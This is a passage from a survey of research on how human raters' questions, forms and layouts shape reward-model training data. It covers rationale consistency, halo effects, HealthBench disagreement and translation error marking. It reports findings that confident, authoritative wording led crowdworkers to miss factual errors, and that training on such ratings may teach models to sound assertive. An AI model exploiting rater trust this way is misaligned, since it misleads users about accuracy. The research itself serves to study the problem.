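Human comments can also supply a checklist for the reward model itself. Many recent reward models write a critique of two replies before choosing one. Developers usually train them by rewarding the correct choice, even when the critique gives bad reasons for it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely such reasons match people's. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, used GPT-5 to split people's written explanations of their preferences into separate, concrete reasons. They then asked 19 language models to judge the same pairs and list their own reasons. Another model matched each list one to one with the human reasons, so that a single vague reason couldn't count several times. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that a model also gave.

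In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred reply B and gave four reasons. Reply A left out the product's name, went over the limit and used hashtags, which the expert considered inappropriate, and B did not mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. Of the expert's four reasons, o3 gave three and o3-mini gave none. The smaller model instead cited B's emojis and its claim that the advertisements were under 100 characters as strengths.

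Most of the expert's reasons are descriptive, so this method uses descriptions to check an evaluation rather than to calculate it. Across all the pairs, even the best models found only about 40% of the human reasons. A model may have had other good reasons, though, and the reason it wrote may not be what caused its choice.

Rewarding a model only for correct choices lowered its rationale consistency from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a score for matching the human reasons. Consistency rose to 37%, and average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger of two models. They also used each version to train a chatbot. The chatbot trained with the version that had learned from reasons scored 69% on an automated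 test of creative writing, compared with 62% for the other. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model's choices stopped agreeing with its own reasons.

Such explanations are expensive to collect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had them for 12,000 pairs of replies and only a preference for another 48,000. They trained one model to list the points that a good critique of any given pair should cover, using the human explanations as examples. A second model marked each point in a reward model's critique as correct, missing or wrong. The reward model earned 1 for the right choice, plus a bonus proportional to

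2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

With two points correct, one missing and one wrong, this comes to 4/7, or 0.57. A wrong choice earned nothing, however good the critique.

A small reward model trained this way averaged 69.2% accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for one rewarded only for correct choices. For a larger model, the figures were 70.3% and 67.4%. The approach of Wang and colleagues did no better than rewarding correct choices in this comparison, but it could use only the 12,000 pairs with explanations, while the others used all 60,000. The critiques still overlapped little with those people had written, and even the larger model trained with the full method scored only 19 out of 100 for agreement with them.

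Li and colleagues also used the reward models to train a chatbot and tested it on IFEval, where software checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit. The chatbot scored 84.8% before this training, 83.7% after training with the reward model that had learned only from correct choices, and 87.1% after training with the one whose critiques had been checked point by point.

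## Controlled experiments on how the question changes the answer

The training experiments seldom changed only the question that people answered. Experiments on raters can do this by showing the same items to separate groups, asking each group a different question and comparing the answers. They test an assumption behind decomposed feedback, that people who describe an output see the same thing as people who judge it. Any difference between the groups would carry into the reward through the rule that combines their ratings.

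### Reporting features and judging violations

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four rules, each forbidding three features, and gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule. They left out features that would require guessing someone's intentions or specialist knowledge. For every item, 20 people who hadn't seen the rule answered a yes/no question about each feature, and the researchers counted a person's answers as a violation if any of them was yes. Another 20 people read the rule and said whether the item broke it, then answered the same three questions to justify their verdict.

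Under all four rules, the people who only reported features produced more violations on average, even though both procedures apply the same rule to the same items.

| Rule | Forbidden features | Extra violations from feature reports |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
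| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

When the researchers tested items one at a time, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Chance alone could produce the 3.5%, because a test at the usual threshold finds a difference up to 5% of the time when none exists. The comment results are therefore evidence of a small average shift, but not of clear disagreements on individual comments.

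The groups differed most on items that people found hard to describe. Among meals where at least a fifth of the feature reports pointed to a different result from the rest, the groups' verdicts differed significantly on 63%. The researchers had also picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the average gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample, where most items are clear.

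### Where the gap could come from

The rule could account for part of the gap, because small errors on three features add up, as they did in the warfarin example. But it can't account for all of it, because the gap already existed before anyone applied the rule. The people who gave verdicts answered the same feature questions about the same photographs, and for 11 of the 12 features they said yes less often.

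Another possibility is that people who know the rule have more information about the context. An outfit might seem revealing at an office but ordinary at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with a third group, who reported features after learning the setting, such as a search for dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". Their reports still differed significantly from the verdicts. The added context did not significantly change the reports for meals and dogs. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

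The order of the questions could also matter, because someone who has just approved a meal may be reluctant to add that it is full of sugar. Earlier psychological experiments found that people revise their view of the facts to fit the verdict they are leaning towards. On a subsample of items, however, verdicts given before the feature questions did not differ significantly from verdicts given after them. This is only partial evidence against an order effect, since people in both orders knew the rule and could have formed a verdict before answering any questions.

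It also made no significant difference whether the researchers asked if an item broke the rule or complied with it. This is evidence against a general habit of answering yes, which would have led people to report more violations under the first wording than under the second.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and released the conditions one after another rather than randomly assigning people to them. They blocked anyone from doing two versions of the same task, but the people who took part in one condition may still have differed from those in the next. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age and gender, though they had those details for only some of the 3,373 participants.

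### Leniency or error

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they judge it. A wrong description merely gets the world wrong, whereas a wrong verdict might harm somebody. A little decision theory makes this precise. Suppose a rater thinks that an item breaks the rule with probability p. A rater who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low will call it a violation only if

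p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. A rater who is 60% sure that a dog is large would then report "large" when describing it and "no violation" when judging it, even though they see the dog the same way both times.

The groups differed most on close calls, as this hypothesis predicts, but so would almost any explanation, because hardly anyone changes their answer when a feature is obvious. The differences between the four rules fit the hypothesis less well. A false accusation seems most likely to hurt someone when it concerns their clothes or comments, yet the gaps were smallest for those rules. The gap for meals was among the largest, even though rejecting a school lunch does little harm. Perhaps this is because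 a full serving of vegetables is harder to recognise in a photograph than short shorts. A more direct test would keep the rule the same and vary the penalty, for example by having the owner of an unsuitable dog face either a reminder or eviction. If leniency explains the gap, the gap should be larger when the penalty is eviction.

Another possibility is that the verdicts are biased. Under the pet rule, a large dog is unsuitable even if the rater feels sorry for it. A lenient verdict on a large dog is therefore a mistake, and so is a report that the dog isn't large. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice can't explain the gap, because the gap also appeared for meals and dogs, which involve no protected group. But raters could still be biased by being systematically too lenient towards everyone.

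The data can't show which of these views is right, because none of the features had a known correct answer. Researchers could fix this by using dogs of known weight and defining "large" as over 25 kilograms, or by using meals with a measured sugar content. They could then see which group was closer to the truth, and whether people who knew the rule had lowered their estimates or raised their standard for saying yes.

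People may also interpret a rule in light of its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both a rule's text and its purpose influenced language models' judgments about violations, and that these judgments tracked human intuitions in this respect. A rater who thinks the pet rule exists to prevent noise and damage might judge that a big, placid dog doesn't violate it. The group that learned the setting had heard something about the purpose and still reported more features. This counts against the explanation, but hearing that a rule has a purpose is different from having to enforce the rule.

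Which answers a developer should use depends on why it is asking. In Coyne's terms, a developer that wants raters to extend its own policy may prefer feature reports, because it can apply the policy to them. If it consults raters because their judgment has authority, replacing their verdicts with a formula would discard that judgment.

### What the gap did to trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, counting people's direct verdicts as correct. Classifiers trained on feature reports were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss was comparable to adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50% to 95% of it. For comments, training on verdicts instead of feature reports improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1%.

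A classifier trained on verdicts has an advantage when it is tested against verdicts. If the test had used feature reports instead, the ranking would probably have been reversed. The experiment therefore shows that the gap between answers to the questions persists after training and is large by machine learning standards, but it does not show which labels are better.

The size of the loss also depends on the combination rule, which here was a fixed if-then statement. A developer could correct some of the gap by fitting weights to a sample of direct verdicts, for instance by requiring more than a bare majority of raters to report that a dog is large. The researchers recommend that models that will make such judgments be trained further on direct verdicts, or at least tested against them.

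### The halo effect

The people who gave verdicts may have let those verdicts affect their descriptions. Raters asked only for descriptions can have the same problem, because they still form a general impression of a reply, and that impression can influence each description through the halo effect. Every description would then partly reflect the same overall impression, and a weighted sum would count it several times.

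The near-perfect correlations between criteria that Belz, Mille and Howcroft cited can't prove a halo effect, and other evaluations have found much lower correlations. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined human ratings for six text-generation tasks and found that most pairs of criteria correlated at less than 0.5. The highest correlation was 0.76, between ratings of how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. This suggests that people can judge criteria separately, although careless rating would also lower the correlations.

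A better test changes the general impression and leaves one feature as it was. If ratings of that feature change anyway, the impression is the likely cause. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had data that allowed such a test. They asked crowdworkers whether replies from four language models, along with human-written reference texts, contained any of ten types of error:

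- harmful content, or claims and offers that a chatbot shouldn't make
- bad grammar or spelling, repetition, or the wrong format
- refusal of a reasonable request, or irrelevant material
- factual errors, misstatements of what the request said, or self-contradiction

A different group rated the overall quality of the same replies from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions.

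As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an obviously bad reply, one the same model had written to a different request. Raters scored it below the other reply in the pair more than 97% of the time, and they correctly marked it as irrelevant. But these replies should contain no more factual errors on average than the model's other replies, because a true statement about sloe gin is still true when shown as the answer to a question about bicycles. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and to count correct but irrelevant information as accurate.

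The raters nevertheless reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched replies. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of a reply and then assume that a bad one is more likely to contain errors. Some raters may instead have misread "factually incorrect" as "the wrong answer to this question", which would not be a halo effect. That explains the self-contradiction ratings less well, because whether a reply contradicts itself does not depend on the request.

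Reports of repetition, refusal and formatting errors did not rise. A rater can easily see whether a reply repeats itself or refuses, but finding a factual error takes knowledge or a search, and finding a contradiction takes close reading. The halo effect may therefore depend on how easily a rater can check an item as well as on whether the item is descriptive. An item such as "names the interaction" should be fairly safe from the effect, but "is factually correct" is not.

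When Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression to the overall ratings, refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. The weight on factual errors may understate how much people care about accuracy, because the regression used errors reported by crowdworkers, who may have missed many of them. The four error types with no weight were also the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of replies, so the regression had little chance of detecting their effect.

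Asking about separate items can also change the overall rating. The people who checked for errors gave an overall score afterwards, and for almost every error type, their scores correlated more strongly with the reported errors than the other group's did. Thinking about a list of errors apparently makes people weigh those errors more heavily, or makes them want to be consistent. A developer who fits a combination rule to overall ratings should therefore collect them from people who haven't seen the list. Otherwise, the weights of the listed features in the regression will partly reflect the effect of listing them.

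### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues then tested whether style affects reports of errors. They instructed five language models to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, in an authoritative and persuasive way, or with no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see the instructions, checked the replies for errors. The researchers checked a sample of replies themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the results after excluding refusals:

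| Tone requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated requests, crowdworkers | Misstated requests, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported about a third as many factual errors in authoritative replies as in cautious ones, although the researchers found more errors in the authoritative replies. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious replies, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The cautious replies may have been more accurate, since they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

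The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 replies for each tone, so the true rates are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. But sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points, and the crowdworkers' rates moved in the opposite direction from the researchers'.

A confident tone may improve raters' general impression of a reply, which then affects their accuracy ratings. It may also make them less inclined to look things up. The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for checking two replies for every type of error, so they had little reason to search for something that sounded right. Crowdworkers also under-reported repetition, which can be spotted without outside knowledge. In authoritative replies, they reported it 1.2% of the time, while the researchers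 reported it 10.5% of the time.

Overall ratings have the same problem, because replies that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on either kind of rating could therefore teach a model to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that this had already happened. Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with equally good ratings, though the models also differed in many other ways.

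These replies came from 2023 models, and accuracy has remained hard for people to judge. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Each answer also carried an indicator of high or low confidence, so participants were not judging unaided. Still, a reward based on such ratings would barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

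Information about who wrote a text can affect ratings in a similar way to tone. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) labelled comments as the work of a human, an AI or both, and asked for ratings of their logic. The labels biased people's judgments of whether a comment was fallacious more than they biased language models' judgments. Developers can remove this influence by not telling raters which model wrote a reply, but a confident tone is harder to hide because it is part of the text.

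### Asking about one thing at a time

If one impression affects every answer on a form, an obvious remedy is to use several forms. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested this on sentences that three systems had written from structured lists of facts. Crowdworkers rated each sentence for informativeness (does it give all the useful information?), naturalness (could a native speaker have produced it?) and overall quality. In one version they rated all three together, and in the other each was a separate task. These are the results on a six-point scale:

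| Measure | Rated together | Rated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Correlation of informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Agreement on naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Agreement on quality | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Agreement on informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 |

When people rated everything together, agreement between raters (measured by the intraclass correlation) was close to zero for both naturalness and quality, yet the two scores correlated at 0.54. If the sentences had caused this correlation, different raters would have agreed about which sentences were good. The correlation must have come mostly from the raters, either through a halo effect or because some people gave high marks to everything.

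Collecting the ratings in separate tasks removed that correlation and made quality ratings far more consistent. But a correlation of zero isn't clearly right either. The definition of quality included fluency, so a sentence that no native speaker would write should have lost marks for quality too. People who rated quality separately seem to have judged mainly whether the facts were there, which would explain why quality ratings became more closely related to informativeness.

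The experiment also changed what crowdworkers saw, not just how many questions they answered. When they rated naturalness separately, they no longer saw the list of facts, because they didn't need it, so they couldn't mark a sentence down for omitting one. Novikova and colleagues think that informativeness and quality remained correlated because raters saw the facts when judging both. What raters saw may therefore have mattered as much as the number of questions.

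The three systems came from a competition called the E2E NLG Challenge. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), its organisers made both changes when they evaluated the entries, collecting naturalness and quality separately and hiding the input when asking about naturalness. The same approach could help with rating chatbot replies. Raters can judge whether a reply contains an apology or whether its claims are true without seeing the user's question, and hiding the question keeps them from confusing a wrong answer with an irrelevant one. They would still need to see it to judge whether a reply answers the question, or to judge claims whose meaning depends on what the user asked.

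In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the task. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a form for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five versions used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
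|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Some may have ticked one box and moved on, even though they could tick two. Others may have focused so much on the difference between hateful and offensive that they treated the labels as alternatives. When people went through the tweets twice, they used each label less often if it came second. Boredom could explain that, but Kern and colleagues did not test for it.

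The effects were large enough to matter for individual tweets. When the researchers took each tweet's most common label under each layout, agreement between layouts on hate speech (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. But with only three people labeling each tweet, much of this disagreement would have occurred between any two groups of annotators, even with identical forms.

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels did worst on a test set that combined all five layouts. Its accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. The models ranked differently for hate speech, and Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly best. In an earlier experiment they cite, people labelled the most tweets offensive when both labels were on one screen, the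 reverse of what Kern and colleagues found, which makes a general recommendation even harder.

Hate speech and offensive language are both partly evaluative labels. According to survey research that Kern and colleagues cite, questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts. If that holds for AI outputs, layout should matter less for "over 200 words" than for "is offensive". That would be an advantage of descriptive items, but this experiment could not test it because it had no purely descriptive label to compare with the other two.

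Separate collection also costs more, because raters have to read each text again. Giving different items to different raters would be cheaper, but it would not reduce the effect of a confident tone that impresses everyone.

### Splitting the reply instead of the question

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) kept the question the same but changed what raters read. Its interface uses GPT-4 to break two long replies into short claims, each containing one piece of information. It shows the less relevant claims in fainter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two replies. Raters can still read the full text, and at the end they choose the more helpful reply.

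In the main experiment, 160 people each made ten comparisons, five with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the reference answers 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one, a statistically significant difference of 4.7 percentage points. The difference rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who reported complete certainty. The new interface added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

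The reference answers came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' preferences collected by Anthropic, and Shi and colleagues treated the most popular choice as correct. The experiment therefore shows that people agreed more with earlier raters, not necessarily that they got better at identifying the more helpful reply. Closer agreement is useful if the earlier votes were sound and the new raters had been skimming, but it isn't an improvement if the earlier raters were misled by a confident tone.

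All the participants also worked from the same pool of ten comparisons, so one or two pairs that suited the interface could account for much of the gain. The team had removed pairs that required specialist knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions like the one on warfarin. A follow-up with 36 people compared the full interface with versions that lacked either the lines or the grey text. Accuracy was 66.7% for the full version, 65.7% without the lines and about 63% without the grey text. With so few people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

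Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the interface isn't suited to judging coherence, tone or style, and one participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. The result also depends on which claims the language model marks as relevant. If it showed a dangerous dose in pale grey, even a careful rater might miss it.

DxHF is only partly decomposed feedback, because raters record an overall choice and don't report on individual features. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, notes that DxHF still ends in a binary preference and suggests that future interfaces could collect more detailed feedback. An obvious next experiment would ask raters to mark each claim as true or false and compare a score calculated from those marks with the overall choice. Breaking up the text might also weaken the effect of a confident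 tone, since a list of bare claims conveys less of it, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

### Changing the question for grader models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the full design of either Balagopalan and colleagues or Hosking and colleagues with replies from current chatbots. Recent studies have more often varied the question given to grader models and measured the models' answers against human ratings.

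In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts compared pairs of answers to research questions and also rated, from 0 to 4, how well each answer covered each item on a rubric. Language models judging the same pairs agreed more with the experts when given a rubric. Without one, the best judge, GPT-4.1 mini, fell 12.7 percentage points short of the level at which experts agreed with each other. With one, it fell 9.6 points short. But the same model rated individual items completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts. A grader that overstates what answers contain can therefore still help rank two of them, as long as it overstates both about equally.

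*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared overall ratings with item-by-item ratings, from both people and models. It combined the item ratings into a preference using a strict rule, under which one reply beats another only if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. This rule reduced agreement between models and people. The rule can't rank two replies when each is better on a different item, which is probably common.

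Models' overall ratings agreed with people's item-by-item ratings better than models' item-by-item ratings agreed with people's overall ratings. The difference was clear in one of three comparisons, with a rank correlation of at least 0.54 versus at most 0.40, but was less than 0.01 in the other two. Different people gave the two kinds of ratings, so some of the disagreement may reflect who answered rather than what they were asked.

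More detailed instructions can also make graders agree more with each other without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a preregistered study, used a procedure that clarifies a rubric without human labels. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, the full procedure clearly increased agreement among the grader models, but their agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the rubric was simply presented as a list of sub-criteria, agreement among the graders fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench.

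## How far raters agree on descriptive and evaluative items

If people can report what a reply contains more reliably than they can judge how good it is, raters given the same items should agree more on descriptive items than on evaluative ones. One of the largest datasets for testing this comes from HealthBench, where OpenAI had physicians independently check whether replies met 34 of the benchmark's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 yes/no answers from 186 physicians.

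A case in this data is one criterion applied to one reply, and two physicians rated nearly all of the 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the answers were yes, two physicians answering yes at random that often would have disagreed on only 35% of cases, so kappa is about 0.36.

### Wording and missing context in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in physicians' answers into three parts. Some physicians said yes more readily than others, which explained 2.4% of the variation. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. This case-specific share includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, since some replies met a criterion that others failed. Judging by the disagreement rate, the real differences make up roughly a quarter of this share.

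To test whether evaluative wording affected agreement, the researchers had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative wording. An increase of one standard deviation in normative wording raised the odds of disagreement by about 22%, enough to move a disagreement rate of 22.5% to about 26%. But wording, criterion length and reply length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

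An effect that explains very little about single cases can still be useful across many thousands of them, so the 1.2% doesn't settle the matter. The test was also weak, because the three models agreed only moderately about which criteria were normative (kappa 0.43). Claude Sonnet 4.5 classed 91% of the criteria as normative and Gemini 3 Pro classed 71%, which left few factual criteria for comparison. Classification errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

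Missing information mattered more. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguity multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that a reply describes the evidence as mixed, but have to guess at details the user left out. If someone asks about taking ibuprofen with "my heart pills", one physician may think of warfarin and another of a statin.

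Part of the effect could come from the criteria instead. Physicians disagreed most (30.0%) on criteria about whether a reply seeks more context, and those criteria probably apply most often to conversations where context is missing. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation. Still, a developer who wants physicians to agree may gain more by adding the missing context to the scenario than by rewording the criteria.

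### HelpSteer2's five attributes

HelpSteer2 allows a more direct comparison, because the same people rated the same replies on all five attributes. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The last column shows how widely the scores varied on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Attribute | First collection | After improvements | Final dataset | Standard deviation |
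|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |

At every stage, raters agreed less on verbosity and complexity, the two mostly descriptive attributes, than on helpfulness. The case for descriptive items would lead us to expect the reverse.

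The final column of kappas is biased in favour of helpfulness, because the NVIDIA team removed replies whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. That can't explain the gap in the first collection, which came before the filtering. Much more of the gap is probably due to the spread of the scores. The replies varied a lot in helpfulness but little in verbosity, which lowers kappa for verbosity. Calculated from the final kappas and standard deviations, the typical difference between two raters was about 0.8 points on helpfulness and 0.7 on verbosity. The exact figures depend on whether the team calculated the standard deviations before or after averaging the raters' scores, but the two differences are similar either way.

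Measured in points, the raters seem to have been about equally precise on both scales, but the helpfulness scores differed more clearly between these particular replies. A five-point verbosity scale is also a poor example of a descriptive item, because each rater has to decide how much detail deserves a 3, whereas nearly everyone would agree on whether a reply is over 200 words.

The team clarified unclear cases, such as whether coherence ratings should take earlier turns into account, and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. These and other changes raised kappa for helpfulness by 0.24, about twice the original gap between helpfulness and verbosity. Correctness had almost the same kappas as helpfulness, but the two scores correlated at 0.94, so raters may largely have recorded one judgment twice.

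An older OpenAI dataset of news summaries shows no clear difference in rater agreement between descriptive and evaluative items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, calculated weighted kappas for 371 summaries that at least two people had rated from 1 to 7. Kappa was 0.50 for factual accuracy and 0.47 for overall quality, a difference well within the margin of error. The two raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but kappa was only moderate because most raters gave mostly 7s.

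*AlignDiff* (2023), a project on simulated robots, reports that annotators agreed well on simple attributes of a robot's movement and less well on its "humanness". This fits the expectation that raters agree more on descriptive items, but the simple attributes came with detailed guidelines, so they may have been better specified as well as more descriptive.

### Yes-or-no answers and partial credit

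Grading a criterion as met or not met is supposed to leave less room for judgment than grading it by degree, and figures in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seem to support this. Its benchmark tests AI systems that search the web and write long reports, using 2,593 criteria that experts wrote for 101 prompts. Nine people and three grader models judged whether the reports met each criterion fully, partially or not at all.

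The team measured agreement by macro F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the grader was right when it gave that answer with how often it gave that answer when humans did. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the possible answers. It was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two.

These figures measure how well grader models match people, not how well people agree with each other. Sharma and colleagues made the two-level version from the three-level answers by converting every "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", which removes any disagreement between those two answers. Random guessing would also score higher with two levels, at about 0.50 compared with about 0.33 for three, if all answers were equally common. Some of the 20-point gap would probably remain after allowing for this, but it would be much smaller.

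The graders' macro F1 depended considerably on how the criteria were worded. Adding short examples raised it by one to four points. When a language model expanded the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, it fell by 15 to 22 points, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the longer versions shifted the criteria's meaning or emphasis.

The clearest sign that agreement depends on the kind of criterion also comes from grader models. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check reports on AI research questions against 931 expert criteria. The two models disagreed on 27.9% of judgments about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Criteria about listing are close to descriptive, but those about depth are less so. Rao and Callison-Burch grouped the criteria by keyword search, and one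 criterion could fall into several groups.

In another test, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini's answers with reference labels for 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Factual accuracy had the highest exact agreement, at 87%, with a kappa of 0.64. Naturalness, a clearly evaluative item, had the highest kappa, at 0.72, but its kappa gave credit for near misses on a scale, which the kappa for accuracy could not do. They warn against ranking types of criteria by reliability because the test covered only six criteria.

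### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have compared error marking with overall scores on a larger scale. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. A combination rule then calculates the score:

score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

In direct assessment, annotators score the translation from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a mixture of the two, called ESA. Annotators mark major and minor errors without naming their type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks in view.

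The researchers tested ESA on English-to-German translations from a campaign by WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Different groups of annotators marked very different numbers of errors in the same translations:

| Annotators | Method | Errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual annotators | ESA | 0.45 |
| Translators from another company | ESA | 1.00 |
| Professionals with MQM experience | MQM | 0.53 |
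| The original WMT annotators | MQM | 3.37 |

The two MQM groups had the same kind of task, but one marked more than six times as many errors as the other. Both ESA and the repeated MQM still ordered 94.9% of pairs of translation systems the same way as the original MQM annotators. Groups can therefore agree on which system is better even when one marks errors much more strictly than the other.

Direct assessment matched the original ranking less well, as did scores calculated from the ESA marks alone, without the annotators' overall scores. The formula has known weaknesses, such as penalising long texts and counting one mistake twice if it affects two words, which annotators could allow for in their overall scores. In this experiment, people did best when they described the faults and then judged the whole, although the methods also used different annotators.

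WMT has since adopted ESA widely. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professionals used it for all but two language pairs, which used MQM. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned a version that shows several translations side by side. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors from 383 annotators in that year's data, none with a recorded type. Marks without types show where a fault is and how serious it is, but not what kind of fault it is, so these campaigns collect less description than MQM does.

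People also disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 for the overlap between human annotations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) suggests that much of the disagreement comes from errors that one side misses. Its highly skilled translators, using a more detailed method called RATE, found 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, while the WMT annotators had found only 21% of the errors that the translators marked.

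Clearer instructions and showing several translations together each made an evaluative rating, the overall score for a translation, more consistent without making it more descriptive. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) gave professional translators a fuller tutorial and a scale that described each range of scores. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100. In a larger experiment, showing three translations at once instead of one lowered the difference from 20.0 to 17.0 points and the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds.

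### Separating a strict rater from a bad reply

When different people rate different replies, a low average can mean a bad reply or a strict rater. Testing organisations use many-facet Rasch models to tell these apart. For a yes/no item, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality of the reply − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater

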